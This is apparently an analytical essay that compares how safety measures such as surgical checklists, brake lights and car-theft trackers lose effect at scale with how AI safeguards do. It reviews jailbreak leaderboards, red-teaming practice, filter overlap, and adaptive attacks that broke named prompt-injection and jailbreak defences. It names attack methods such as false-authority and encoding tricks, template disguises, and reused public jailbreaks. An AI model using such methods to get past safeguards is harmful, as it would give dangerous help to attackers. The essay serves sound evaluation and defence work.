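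Scotland introduced the surgical checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national safety programme. Hospitals trained their staff and put up charts in operating theatres showing how often each team used the checklist. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues) analysed 6.8 million hospital admissions for surgery between 2000 and 2014. The death rate had hardly changed before 2008, but it fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year while the checklist was being introduced. By 2014 it was about 37 percent lower than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. Death rates for patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement.

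The midpoints of Ontario's two periods were nine months apart. At Scotland's pace, the death rate would have fallen by about 0.05 percentage points in that time, and Ontario's fell by 0.06. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted deaths differently, but Ontario could have been at the start of a similar decline. Its death rate could equally have fallen because surgical results tend to improve over time anyway.

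South Carolina offered its hospitals a voluntary twelve-step programme with coaching and team training. The table shows the results from Mathias (2017) beside the others. The rows cover different kinds of patients, so only the changes within a row mean much.

| Setting | How the checklist arrived | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | Research project | 1.5% | 0.8% |
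| Ontario, 101 hospitals | Government published reported use | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| South Carolina, 14 hospitals | Completed the programme | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| South Carolina, 44 hospitals | Did not take part | 3.5% | 3.71% |
| Scotland, 2000 and 2014 | National programme with training | 0.76% | 0.46% |

In the 14 South Carolina hospitals, the death rate fell by 16 percent. The usually reported fall of 22 percent is relative to the other hospitals, where the rate rose.

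In a published debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019), Haynes and Gawande argue that the checklist works if hospitals get time and support, and that Ontario's hospitals got neither. Ontario did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals reported a special effort or educational programme. David Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick reply that the good results come from picking out the hospitals or patients that did well. Across South Carolina, the programme had no measurable effect on deaths. A hospital that completes twelve voluntary steps probably differs from others in many ways that help its patients.

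They make the same objection to a well-known Dutch study, in which patients whose teams had fully completed the checklist had less than half the usual odds of dying. Biffl and colleagues add that the teams completed the checklist less often in emergencies and for sicker patients, so the comparison partly reflects how ill the patients were. Haynes and Gawande accept that such studies may simply identify teams that were able to improve, but reply that those teams still need tools.

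Better evidence is scarce. By the time of the debate, only one randomised trial had been published. It took place in two hospitals and found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, reviewed three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths, but González Mariño rated confidence in them as critically low.

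The 2009 and Ontario studies show that a whole health system can report almost universal use of a checklist without getting anything like the halving of deaths seen in the first trial. We cannot tell from them how much of the shortfall came from careless use, because the hospitals and patients also differed, and the original result may have been partly due to luck or to the extra care people take when they know researchers are watching. To separate these causes, researchers would have to randomly assign hospitals to receive the checklist alone, the checklist with training, or neither.

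### Four developers under the same attacks

Outsiders can rarely watch an AI company build its safeguards, but they can attack the finished product. FAR.AI did this in July 2026 with leading models from four companies for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 jailbreaking tricks, such as claiming false authority or putting the request into a simple code, mostly from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more by hand.

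The team tried the attacks on harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. If an attack did well in two smaller rounds, the team tried it on all 72 requests in a domain. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it got detailed, relevant answers to at least 75 percent of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
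|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would really cost. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because the automated judge missed about 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers found in a sample.

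The zeros don't rule out working attacks, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the result as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If 0.3 percent of all possible combinations worked on a model, a random sample of 1,000 would still have about a 5 percent chance of missing every one. The tricks can form more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3 percent would be more than 300,000 working attacks. FAR.AI also left out iterative attacks, which adapt over many tries, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. These attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models.

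FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably gets harmful help. Timm and colleagues say developers could close the gaps they found with defences that other companies already use and have described publicly, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning.

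So the weaker results do not seem to come from a lack of known methods, and they may not come from a lack of skill either. An outsider cannot tell whether a company built a monitor badly, did not build one, or decided that a stricter one would annoy too many customers.

Expert attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, which did no better than the older model in the other four domains. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, discussed this pattern on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* He explains it partly by saying that companies began with biology, where their voluntary commitments were concentrated, and that safeguards take about a year to mature. Like AISI, he also thinks that some areas are easier to defend than others, with biology easier than chemistry. On this account, the companies know how to protect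 their models but have done so only in some areas.

### An old jailbreak and a setting

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report a clearer case of neglect in *Security Stress Test*. In May 2026 they tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It refused every harmful request they made directly, so a developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that its refusal training worked perfectly. But three simple jailbreaks succeeded on 98 to 100 percent of requests in every domain.

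One of the three was a jailbreak that someone had published on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on the new model unchanged and took about 15 minutes of effort. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes. The testers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have blocked a jailbreak it knew about, which it can't do on downloaded copies.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also weaken the safeguards without meaning to. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, attacks spread over several messages succeeded about 45 percentage points less often. Conley and Chang both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, and they tested the model without the extra filters that a finished product might have. Still, the gap is large enough to matter to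 a company choosing the faster mode. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings, so the Leaderboard may make the versions that some customers use look safer than they are.

### Red teaming as routine work

Red teaming used to be a research project and is now a regular part of releasing a model. Developers have their own red teams, and government institutes, non-profits such as FAR.AI and SecureBio, and security companies also test models. Some independent researchers test models uninvited. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that people who find a jailbreak this way face inconsistent reporting channels and confidentiality agreements that stop them from publishing, and that they may be breaking the company's rules just by looking for one.

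The time a tester needs depends heavily on the model. Gleave says that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model, whereas a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-defended models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A short test can therefore expose a weak model but provides little information about a strong one. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes three weeks to find on average and is equally likely to be found at any moment. A team with one week has a 28 percent chance of finding it, and a team with six weeks has an 86 percent chance. If a developer's first evaluation lasted six weeks and its routine tests last one, the later reports will look better even though the safeguards are the same.

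FAR.AI also had limited time. It tested the three newest models on its Leaderboard, including the two that scored zero, in one week in July.

Results also depend on who is testing. The Leaderboard isolates this effect unusually well because its random and expert attacks used the same tricks, models and judge. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8 percent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46 percent of those built by the experienced red-teamer. A team that combined tricks without knowing which ones tend to work would have thought the model far safer than it was. However, both methods found the same weak spots, and both found nothing on the two strongest models.

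Separate teams differ in their choice of attacks as well. The cloud company Ubicloud tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a public benchmark based on two published jailbreaking methods. It gave the model 93.5 out of 100 for resisting them and 84 for refusing plain harmful requests. FAR.AI found that the model refused every direct harmful request but had almost no resistance to jailbreaks. A buyer who read only one of these reports would get the wrong idea of where the model is weak.

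Testers and developers may agree on what happened but disagree about whether it matters. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reported what it considered a serious universal jailbreak to one developer, the developer replied that fixing such things was "not on our roadmap". Another developer treated the same kind of finding as top priority. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, or to compare them between models. Two companies can therefore both report that they red-team every model, even if only one fixes the problems its testers find.

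### Getting better with practice

Skill can also rise after adoption. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a review of team training in surgery, describes a study in which each additional quarter of training was associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. The gains may not last unless they are maintained. In another programme, the death rate fell from 2.7 to 1 percent within nine months but had risen to 1.5 percent a year later.

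AI developers have improved too. Timm and colleagues credit the best safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated testing and repair. Anthropic introduced its layered defences in May 2025 and OpenAI in July, and both companies' current safeguards are much harder to break than their first ones. Gleave worked on this problem for a decade and mostly expected attackers to keep the advantage, but now thinks defenders can win, at least in stopping models from giving detailed help with clearly harmful requests.

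If other developers also need about a year, a test soon after they adopt a safeguard will understate what it can eventually do for them. Ontario's critics made the same argument about the checklist. But the safeguard will improve only if someone makes the repairs. When DeepSeek released a new model, the jailbreak that people had shared for the old one still worked.

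## Habituation, overlap and displacement when a measure is everywhere

A safety technique's benefit could change as more developers adopt it, even if they all ran it as well as its inventors did. People stop noticing a measure they see every day. Developers add it to products that other safeguards already protect. Offenders who encounter it may switch to a product without it. If one version becomes standard, a single flaw affects everyone who uses that version. These effects depend on s, the adoption share in the function b(x, q, a, s), so a trial held when s is near zero cannot measure them.

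### Drivers and the third brake light

American cars have a third brake light in the middle, at about the height of the rear window, where the driver behind is most likely to be looking. It shortens that driver's reaction time by about a tenth of a second. Reilly, Kurke and Buckenmaier (1981), in *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp*, fitted the lamp to half of a fleet of 5,400 telephone company cars, which together drove 55 million miles in a year. The cars with the lamp had 53 percent fewer relevant rear-end collisions than those without it. An earlier trial with Washington taxis found a 54 percent reduction, and one with New York taxis found 51 percent.

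The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, then required the lamp on all new cars from September 1985. Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*, tracked the lamp's effect for ten years in police records from eight states. The lamp reduced rear impacts by 8.5 percent in 1987, but by only 4.3 percent from 1989 to 1995.

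The trials counted only crashes in which the front driver was braking, since the lamp is off at other times. The later figures cover all rear impacts, because police records do not reliably show whether the driver had braked. In the trials, about two-thirds of rear impacts happened during braking, so a 53 percent reduction in those crashes equals a 35 percent reduction in all rear impacts. The table uses the same ratio to convert the later results.

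| Evidence | Reduction in rear impacts during braking | Reduction in all rear impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Washington taxis | 54% | 36% |
| Telephone company cars | 53% | 35% |
| New York taxis | 51% | 34% |
| Police records, 1986 | about 8% | 5.1% |
| Police records, 1987 | about 13% | 8.5% |
| Police records, 1988 | about 11% | 7.2% |
| Police records, 1989–95 | about 6.5% | 4.3% |

The fall from 53 to 4.3 percent is roughly twelvefold. The narrower measure accounts for a factor of 1.5. The reduction in all rear impacts shrank by a factor of four between the trials and 1987, then halved by 1989.

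The most natural explanation for the last of these drops is that drivers got used to the lamp, because the data and the method stayed the same while more cars had it. About a quarter of cars had the lamp in 1987 and most did by 1995, although the effect had levelled off by 1989. *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996), an independent study of insurance claims, found a similar average reduction of 5 percent for 1986 to 1991.

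The fourfold drop before 1987 is harder to interpret. Some drivers may already have got used to the lamp by then, but the trials also differed in other ways. Two of the three used big-city taxis, and the drivers reported their own crashes, most of which were minor (Kahane, 1989, *An Evaluation of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps Based on 1987 Data*). The trials were also small. A national sample from summer 1986 included 1,571 struck cars with the lamp, 15 times as many as the trials had. Still, three trials with nearly identical results are unlikely to have been wrong mainly by chance.

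If habituation weakened the lamp's effect, the effect should have been largest in 1986, when the fewest cars had the lamp, but it was smaller than in 1987. Kahane and Hertz offer no explanation.

Part of the apparent decline came from a statistical error. Kahane's 1989 report put the reduction in 1987 at 11.3 percent, but Kahane and Hertz later lowered it to 8.5 because the first analysis had corrected too strongly for age in newer cars. Rear impacts make up a smaller share of a car's crashes as it ages, perhaps because old cars pass to younger, more aggressive drivers who run into things. In Florida in 1987, cars from the 1986 model year had 7 percent fewer rear impacts, relative to other crashes, than 1985 cars, but 20 percent more than 1980 cars, even though most of the 1980 cars had no lamp. The correction accounts for nearly 3 of the 7 points between the published 11.3 percent and the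 later 4.3, so someone who compared only those two figures would have blamed too much of the drop on habituation.

The lamp also lost its advantage in pile-ups. In 1987 it had worked better in crashes involving three or more vehicles than in crashes between two, and Kahane suggested this was because drivers could see the lamp two cars ahead. In 1989 to 1995 the reduction was only 2.5 percent in pile-ups and 5.5 percent in two-vehicle crashes. Kahane and Hertz suggest that drivers who are used to the lamp find it easier to ignore when it is further away, and add that tall vans and tinted windows may have blocked the view.

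Light trucks provide another check because they got the lamp between the 1991 and 1994 model years, when drivers had already been seeing it on cars for years. If habituation explains the decline in cars, the effect in trucks should have started near the long-term level. It did, at 5 percent, but the margin of error runs from 0.3 to 9.4 percent, so an early peak like the one in cars remains possible.

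The lamp is well worth having even at 4.3 percent. Kahane and Hertz estimate that once every car and light truck has one, the lamps will cost $206 million a year and save $655 million a year in property damage and related costs (both in 1994 dollars). They estimate that the lamps will also prevent 58,000 to 70,000 injuries a year, but have little or no effect on deaths. If the savings are proportional to the effect, the lamps would pay for themselves with a reduction of about 1.4 percent.

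The original decision was still justified despite such a large error, partly because NHTSA had been cautious elsewhere in its forecast, assuming, for example, that the lamp would have no effect in rural crashes. If its forecast of $434 million a year was in 1982 dollars, like the cost estimate beside it, it equals about $670 million in 1994 dollars. That is almost exactly the later estimate, even though NHTSA had assumed an effect nearly eight times as large.

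AI safeguards that rely on a person's attention could lose some of their effect in the same way. A user may read the first few requests to approve an AI agent's actions and then start approving them without reading them. A trial with people who had never seen such requests would miss this. Habituation matters much less for a classifier that blocks content automatically, but such a classifier may duplicate the work of other safeguards.

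### What a filter adds to a model that already refuses

Suppose a filter stops 90 of 100 attacks on a model with no other protection. A developer then adds it to a model whose refusal training already stops 80 of the same attacks. The filter now stops only 10 more attacks, half of the 20 that get past the refusal training.

| | Refusal training stops the attack | Refusal training fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
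| Filter stops the attack | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Filter fails | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The filter works as well as it did in its trial, but 80 of the 90 attacks it can stop would have failed anyway, so it stops only 10 more. If it had caught 90 percent of the 20 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, matching its overall rate, it would have stopped 18 more. In practice, attacks that get past one safeguard are often better disguised, which makes them harder for the next safeguard to catch too.

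The table also shows that the two safeguards together stop no more attacks than the filter alone. A developer that had installed the filter first would find that refusal training stopped no additional attacks. The credit each safeguard gets depends on the order in which someone counts them, as with the shares of a loss in the first section.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the safeguards always fail in the same situations, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai also compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses, but the comparison was theoretical and did not measure any failures.

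In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) measured the overlap between real filters by running five jailbreak methods against two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. A pair of output filters alone reduced attack success by 83.7 percent. A pair of input filters alone reduced it by 82.3 percent, and both pairs together reduced it by 94.6 percent. The output filters therefore added only 12.3 percentage points when the input filters were already in place.

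The results behind this average varied widely between attacks. SeqBreak, which disguises a harmful request inside a template, worked on 19 of 100 requests to Vicuna with the input filters in place and on 20 when the output filters were added. ReNeLLM, which uses another language model to write the attack, worked on 48 requests with the input filters alone but on only 4 when the output filters were added. An output filter could therefore look almost useless or very effective as a second layer, depending on which of these attacks an evaluator chose.

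Luo and Han used older models partly because their attacks almost never worked on the strongest ones, which left little to measure. This is a sensible way to compare filters, but it makes them look more valuable than they would be to a developer with a well-defended model. The two pairs of filters also reduced attack success by 92.3 percent on a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, but from a much lower starting rate.

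| | Average success without filters | Average success with both pairs | Benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | 95.9% | 5.3% | 90.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1% | 0.3% | 27.8 |

The two rows use different lists of harmful requests, so the comparison is approximate, but the benefit in percentage points (b) is less than a third as large on the newer model. The drawback does not shrink with the benefit. On GPT-5.4-mini, the filters blocked 8 percent of a set of harmless prompts, none of which the model had rejected without them.

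Some models give so few harmful answers that an added defence can do little to reduce them. In tests described in *SoK* (2026), the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 2.5 percent of the time without any added defence. The Erase-and-Check defence reduced this to zero, but raised over-refusal from 8 to 46.8 percent. Several other defences increased the rate of harmful answers.

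A second safeguard can be worth keeping even if it adds little protection now. In the invented example, if someone finds a jailbreak that defeats the refusal training but does not help against the filter, the number of attacks that only the filter stops rises from 10 to 90. Until that happens, the filter is mostly useful as insurance, and a test against today's attacks does not measure that benefit.

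### Where the blocked attempts go

A safeguard can block a request at one company without preventing any harm if the person takes the request to another company. Suppose a new safeguard blocks 75 harmful requests that a model used to answer, and users take 60 of them to another model that answers 80 percent of them. Those users get 48 answers, so the total number of harmful answers falls by 27 instead of 75. The first developer's evaluation would still show a reduction of 75.

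Car theft offers better evidence on displacement than AI does, because police and insurers also record thefts of unprotected cars. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has one, so thieves cannot avoid protected cars.

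Car theft fell sharply in the central cities where Lojack trackers were available, and less in the rest of the state. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary of the research, reports that thefts fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles, though these are total changes and may have had other causes. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas an extra tracker brought society benefits of up to 15 times its cost, but that the people who bought trackers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. A trial comparing theft rates for cars with and without trackers in the same city would have missed the benefit entirely, because thieves were equally likely to steal either kind.

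In Mexico, by contrast, the same device shifted some thefts to other car owners. Ford installed it in certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 a year. But thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by about 22 a year, which offset 18 percent of the reduction. Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, which suggests that many thieves wanted parts for particular cars.

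This kind of displacement also misleads evaluators who use the unprotected places as a control group. If the two groups of cars had been the same size and started with the same number of thefts, the protected group would have ended up with 141 fewer thefts than the unprotected group, even though the total had fallen by only 97. The comparison counts each displaced theft twice, once as a decrease in the protected group and once as an increase in the control group. Gonzalez-Navarro avoided this by comparing each group with its own earlier theft rate.

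Burglars also respond to visible protection. Kristen Coll's thesis *Alarming Behavior* found that burglar alarms divert some burglaries to homes without them, although their overall effect on society is probably still positive.

AI safeguards are more like Ford's advertised trackers than the hidden ones, because anyone can send a model a request and see whether it answers. Switching models is also much easier than stealing a car in another state, and FAR.AI's tests showed that some leading models are easy to break. More than 18 percent of blocked attempts might therefore move elsewhere, but this is a guess.

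In the clearest AI example of displacement, people moved the models themselves to another site. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models designed to generate images of real people, which users had been using to make sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* treated the ban as a serious setback for those users. But they had downloaded many of the models before Civitai removed them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later reported that they had uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, another model-sharing site. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a study by the non-profit AI Forensics, which found that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making sexual deepfakes.

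These reports show that banned models can move quickly to another site, but they don't show how many images people made before and after the ban. The ban may still have reduced the total by making the models harder to find or use. There is even less evidence for chatbots, because a company can see that it refused a request but normally can't see whether the same person got an answer elsewhere.

Displacement should become less of a problem as unprotected targets disappear. Graham Farrell, of the University of Leeds, attributes three decades of falling car theft in the United States to the spread of engine immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without the right key. Once most cars have immobilisers, a thief who gives up on one car is likely to find that the next has one too. AI developers cannot eliminate unprotected targets just by protecting every new model, because people will still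 have copies of the old open-weight ones.

### When many products share one safeguard

Wide adoption often means that many developers use the same safeguard. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most AI systems in commercial use rely on safeguard classifiers. Developers can build their own or use one from a large company. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) gives OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard as typical examples. Both sort text into fixed categories of harm that they learned from a limited set of examples. They can therefore miss subtler harms or harmful text in some languages, and every product that relies on the same classifier has the same gaps.

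Meta also offers LlamaFirewall, a set of filters for AI agents. Meta uses the filters in its own products, according to *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that other developers can use them for free if they have no more than 700 million monthly users, and that the filters reduced the share of attacks that succeeded in one test from 17.6 to 1.7 percent.

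LlamaFirewall includes a version of PromptGuard, a small input filter. When Luo and Han tested PromptGuard alone, it completely blocked two of their five attacks but did not help against ReNeLLM, which worked on 94 of 100 requests to Vicuna with the filter and 91 without it. Every developer that used PromptGuard as its only filter would share this weakness. LlamaFirewall's other layers may catch what PromptGuard misses.

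Products can also share a weakness without sharing software. Luo and Han tried SeqBreak on six models from four developers, with up to 36 attempts per request and no added filters. It worked on at least 97 of 100 requests for five of the models and on 60 of 100 for the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4. Other attacks worked less consistently across models. Flip, for example, worked on 80 requests to GPT-4o but on none to Claude Sonnet 4.

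A filter may share weaknesses with the model it checks. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that this can happen when both are foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), and calls for ways to measure how likely they are to fail together.

Shared weaknesses may not reduce the average benefit, so they may not appear in B(later). Suppose 100 products each have a 1 percent chance per year that someone breaks their filter. If the filters break independently, there is a 63 percent chance each year that at least one breaks, but almost no chance that they all do. If the products share one filter, there is a 99 percent chance each year that nothing happens and a 1 percent chance that all 100 products lose their protection at once. In both cases, an average of one product a year loses its protection.

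A few years without an incident are weak evidence that a shared filter is safe. A filter with a 1 percent annual risk of failure has a 95 percent chance of getting through five years without one. Sharing does let the supplier fix every product with one update, and it may give a small company a better filter than it could build itself. But developers that run their own copy are protected only once they install the update.

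## Fixed tests against attackers who respond

The 1 percent annual risk in the last example was an assumption. A real filter's risk depends on how hard people try to break it, and a static test provides little information about this because it uses a fixed list of old attacks.

Suppose an attack can take 1,000 forms and a defence blocks 999 of them. A static test that tries each form once will give an attack success rate of 0.1 percent. An attacker who finds the remaining form can reuse it and succeed 100 percent of the time. Both figures are correct, but the first is an average over all 1,000 forms, and an adaptive attacker needs only one that works.

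The gap widens if inventors train a defence on public collections of attacks and test it on similar ones. A good score then mostly shows that the defence blocks attacks like those it was trained on.

### Ten years of broken image defences

Researchers had already made this mistake with image classifiers. By 2014 they knew that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and over the next decade they proposed many defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that later tests found flaws in most of these defences. The testers often used standard attacks that already existed when the inventors published, so the inventors could have found the flaws themselves.

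According to *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), even a simple version of the problem, in which an attacker may change each pixel only slightly, was still largely unsolved in 2025. Developers got meaningful protection from one approach, generating new attacks on the model throughout its training, but only against the kinds of attack they generated.

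The field also developed a way to detect bad tests, which is to let the attacker change a picture without limit. Such an attacker can simply replace the picture with a different one, so if the defence still seems to work, the test must have been flawed. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check does not carry over easily to language models, because automated attacks often fail even when the model has no added defence and the attacker has no limits. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was weak.

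Scoring is also harder, because deciding whether an answer is harmful takes more judgement than checking whether a classifier has mislabelled a cat. Researchers often leave this decision to another language model. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could use the same model as its filter and block everything it flags as harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score, even if the model had missed some harmful answers.

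Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences for language models are now tested less well than defences for image classifiers were a decade earlier. Most people who propose a defence reuse fixed lists of old attacks or run general-purpose attack programs without adapting them to the defence. They cite Meta's LlamaFirewall as an example.

### Twelve defences in October 2025

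Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Family | Defence | How it is meant to work | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
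| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to resist known attacks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Screens text with a separate classifier | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 94% |
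| Filtering | Model Armor | Screens text with a separate classifier | 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the model still follows a hidden instruction | every case tested |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against a static test, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had attack success rates as low as 1 percent. MetaSecAlign's inventors had reported 2 percent.

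For each defence, the team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work. Some came from a program that used the model's internal calculations, some from a language model that learned from its failures, and some from a program that produced many variants and kept the promising ones. The team also ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and together they beat every challenge.

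The contestants and the search program attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each, while the program, with up to 800 tries per scenario, succeeded in 69 percent. Much of the contestants' advantage came from having many people try. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program.

These attackers had information that real attackers might lack. The search program could see how confident a filter was that an attack was harmful, and the language model could read the inventors' description of the defence. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, and did not try to measure how much effort breaking it would take.

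The study also left out one promising group of defences, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so it does not show that every kind of defence fails. Most of the study's attacks would have been certain to fail against these defences, because the agent reads the hidden instructions too late for them to change the plan. However, these defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

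### How much protection was left

A high attack success rate does not by itself mean that a defence is useless, because adaptive attacks also work better on undefended models. Calculating the benefit b therefore requires the undefended rate too. Nasr and colleagues published both rates for tests on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. The table shows their results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the benefits calculated from them.

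| Added defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Benefit, static (points) | Benefit, adaptive (points) | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | | | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 9 | 5 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 4 | 6 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 2 | 10 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 15 | 10 | 39% |
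| MELON | 0% | 89% | 30 | 11 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 30 | 29 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard look equally good on the static test, where both reduce the attack success rate from 30 percent to zero. Against adaptive attacks, MELON's benefit falls to 11 points, while PIGuard's falls only to 29, even though the attacks break PIGuard 71 percent of the time. But the agent completes only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it, which few companies would accept.

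MetaSecAlign lost much more of its benefit against adaptive attacks. It is a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so it can be compared directly with the original model. Retraining reduced the success rate of static attacks from 35 to 5 percent, but reduced that of adaptive attacks only from 100 to 96 percent.

A static test can also miss a real benefit. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack without any added defence, so no defence could improve its score. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 75 percent of the time without a defence and 47 percent of the time with Spotlighting, which had barely helped Gemini. Each figure comes from about 80 scenarios, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the 28-point drop probably is not.

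The gap between static and adaptive attacks persisted in newer models in June 2026. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Ready-made disguises worked in at most 0.2 percent of roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from programs that rewrote a request after the model refused it, usually within one or two rewrites. FAR.AI's score of zero for Fable 5 did not cover such attacks.

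### Two hundred tries

For an attacker who keeps trying, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries, each with probability p, is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.5 percent and n at 200, this is about 63 percent.

A success rate of 0.5 percent is realistic for a well-defended model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. For an attack to count as successful, the agent had to do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, give the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, ten tries on Gemini 2.5 Pro would give almost the same chance of success as 200 tries on Claude Opus 4.5.

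The formula can be badly wrong if targets differ in difficulty. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model in July 2026, gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table compares these numbers with the formula's predictions. All figures are for the model with its reasoning mode on and no extra safeguards.

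| Setting | Tries per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Prediction if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

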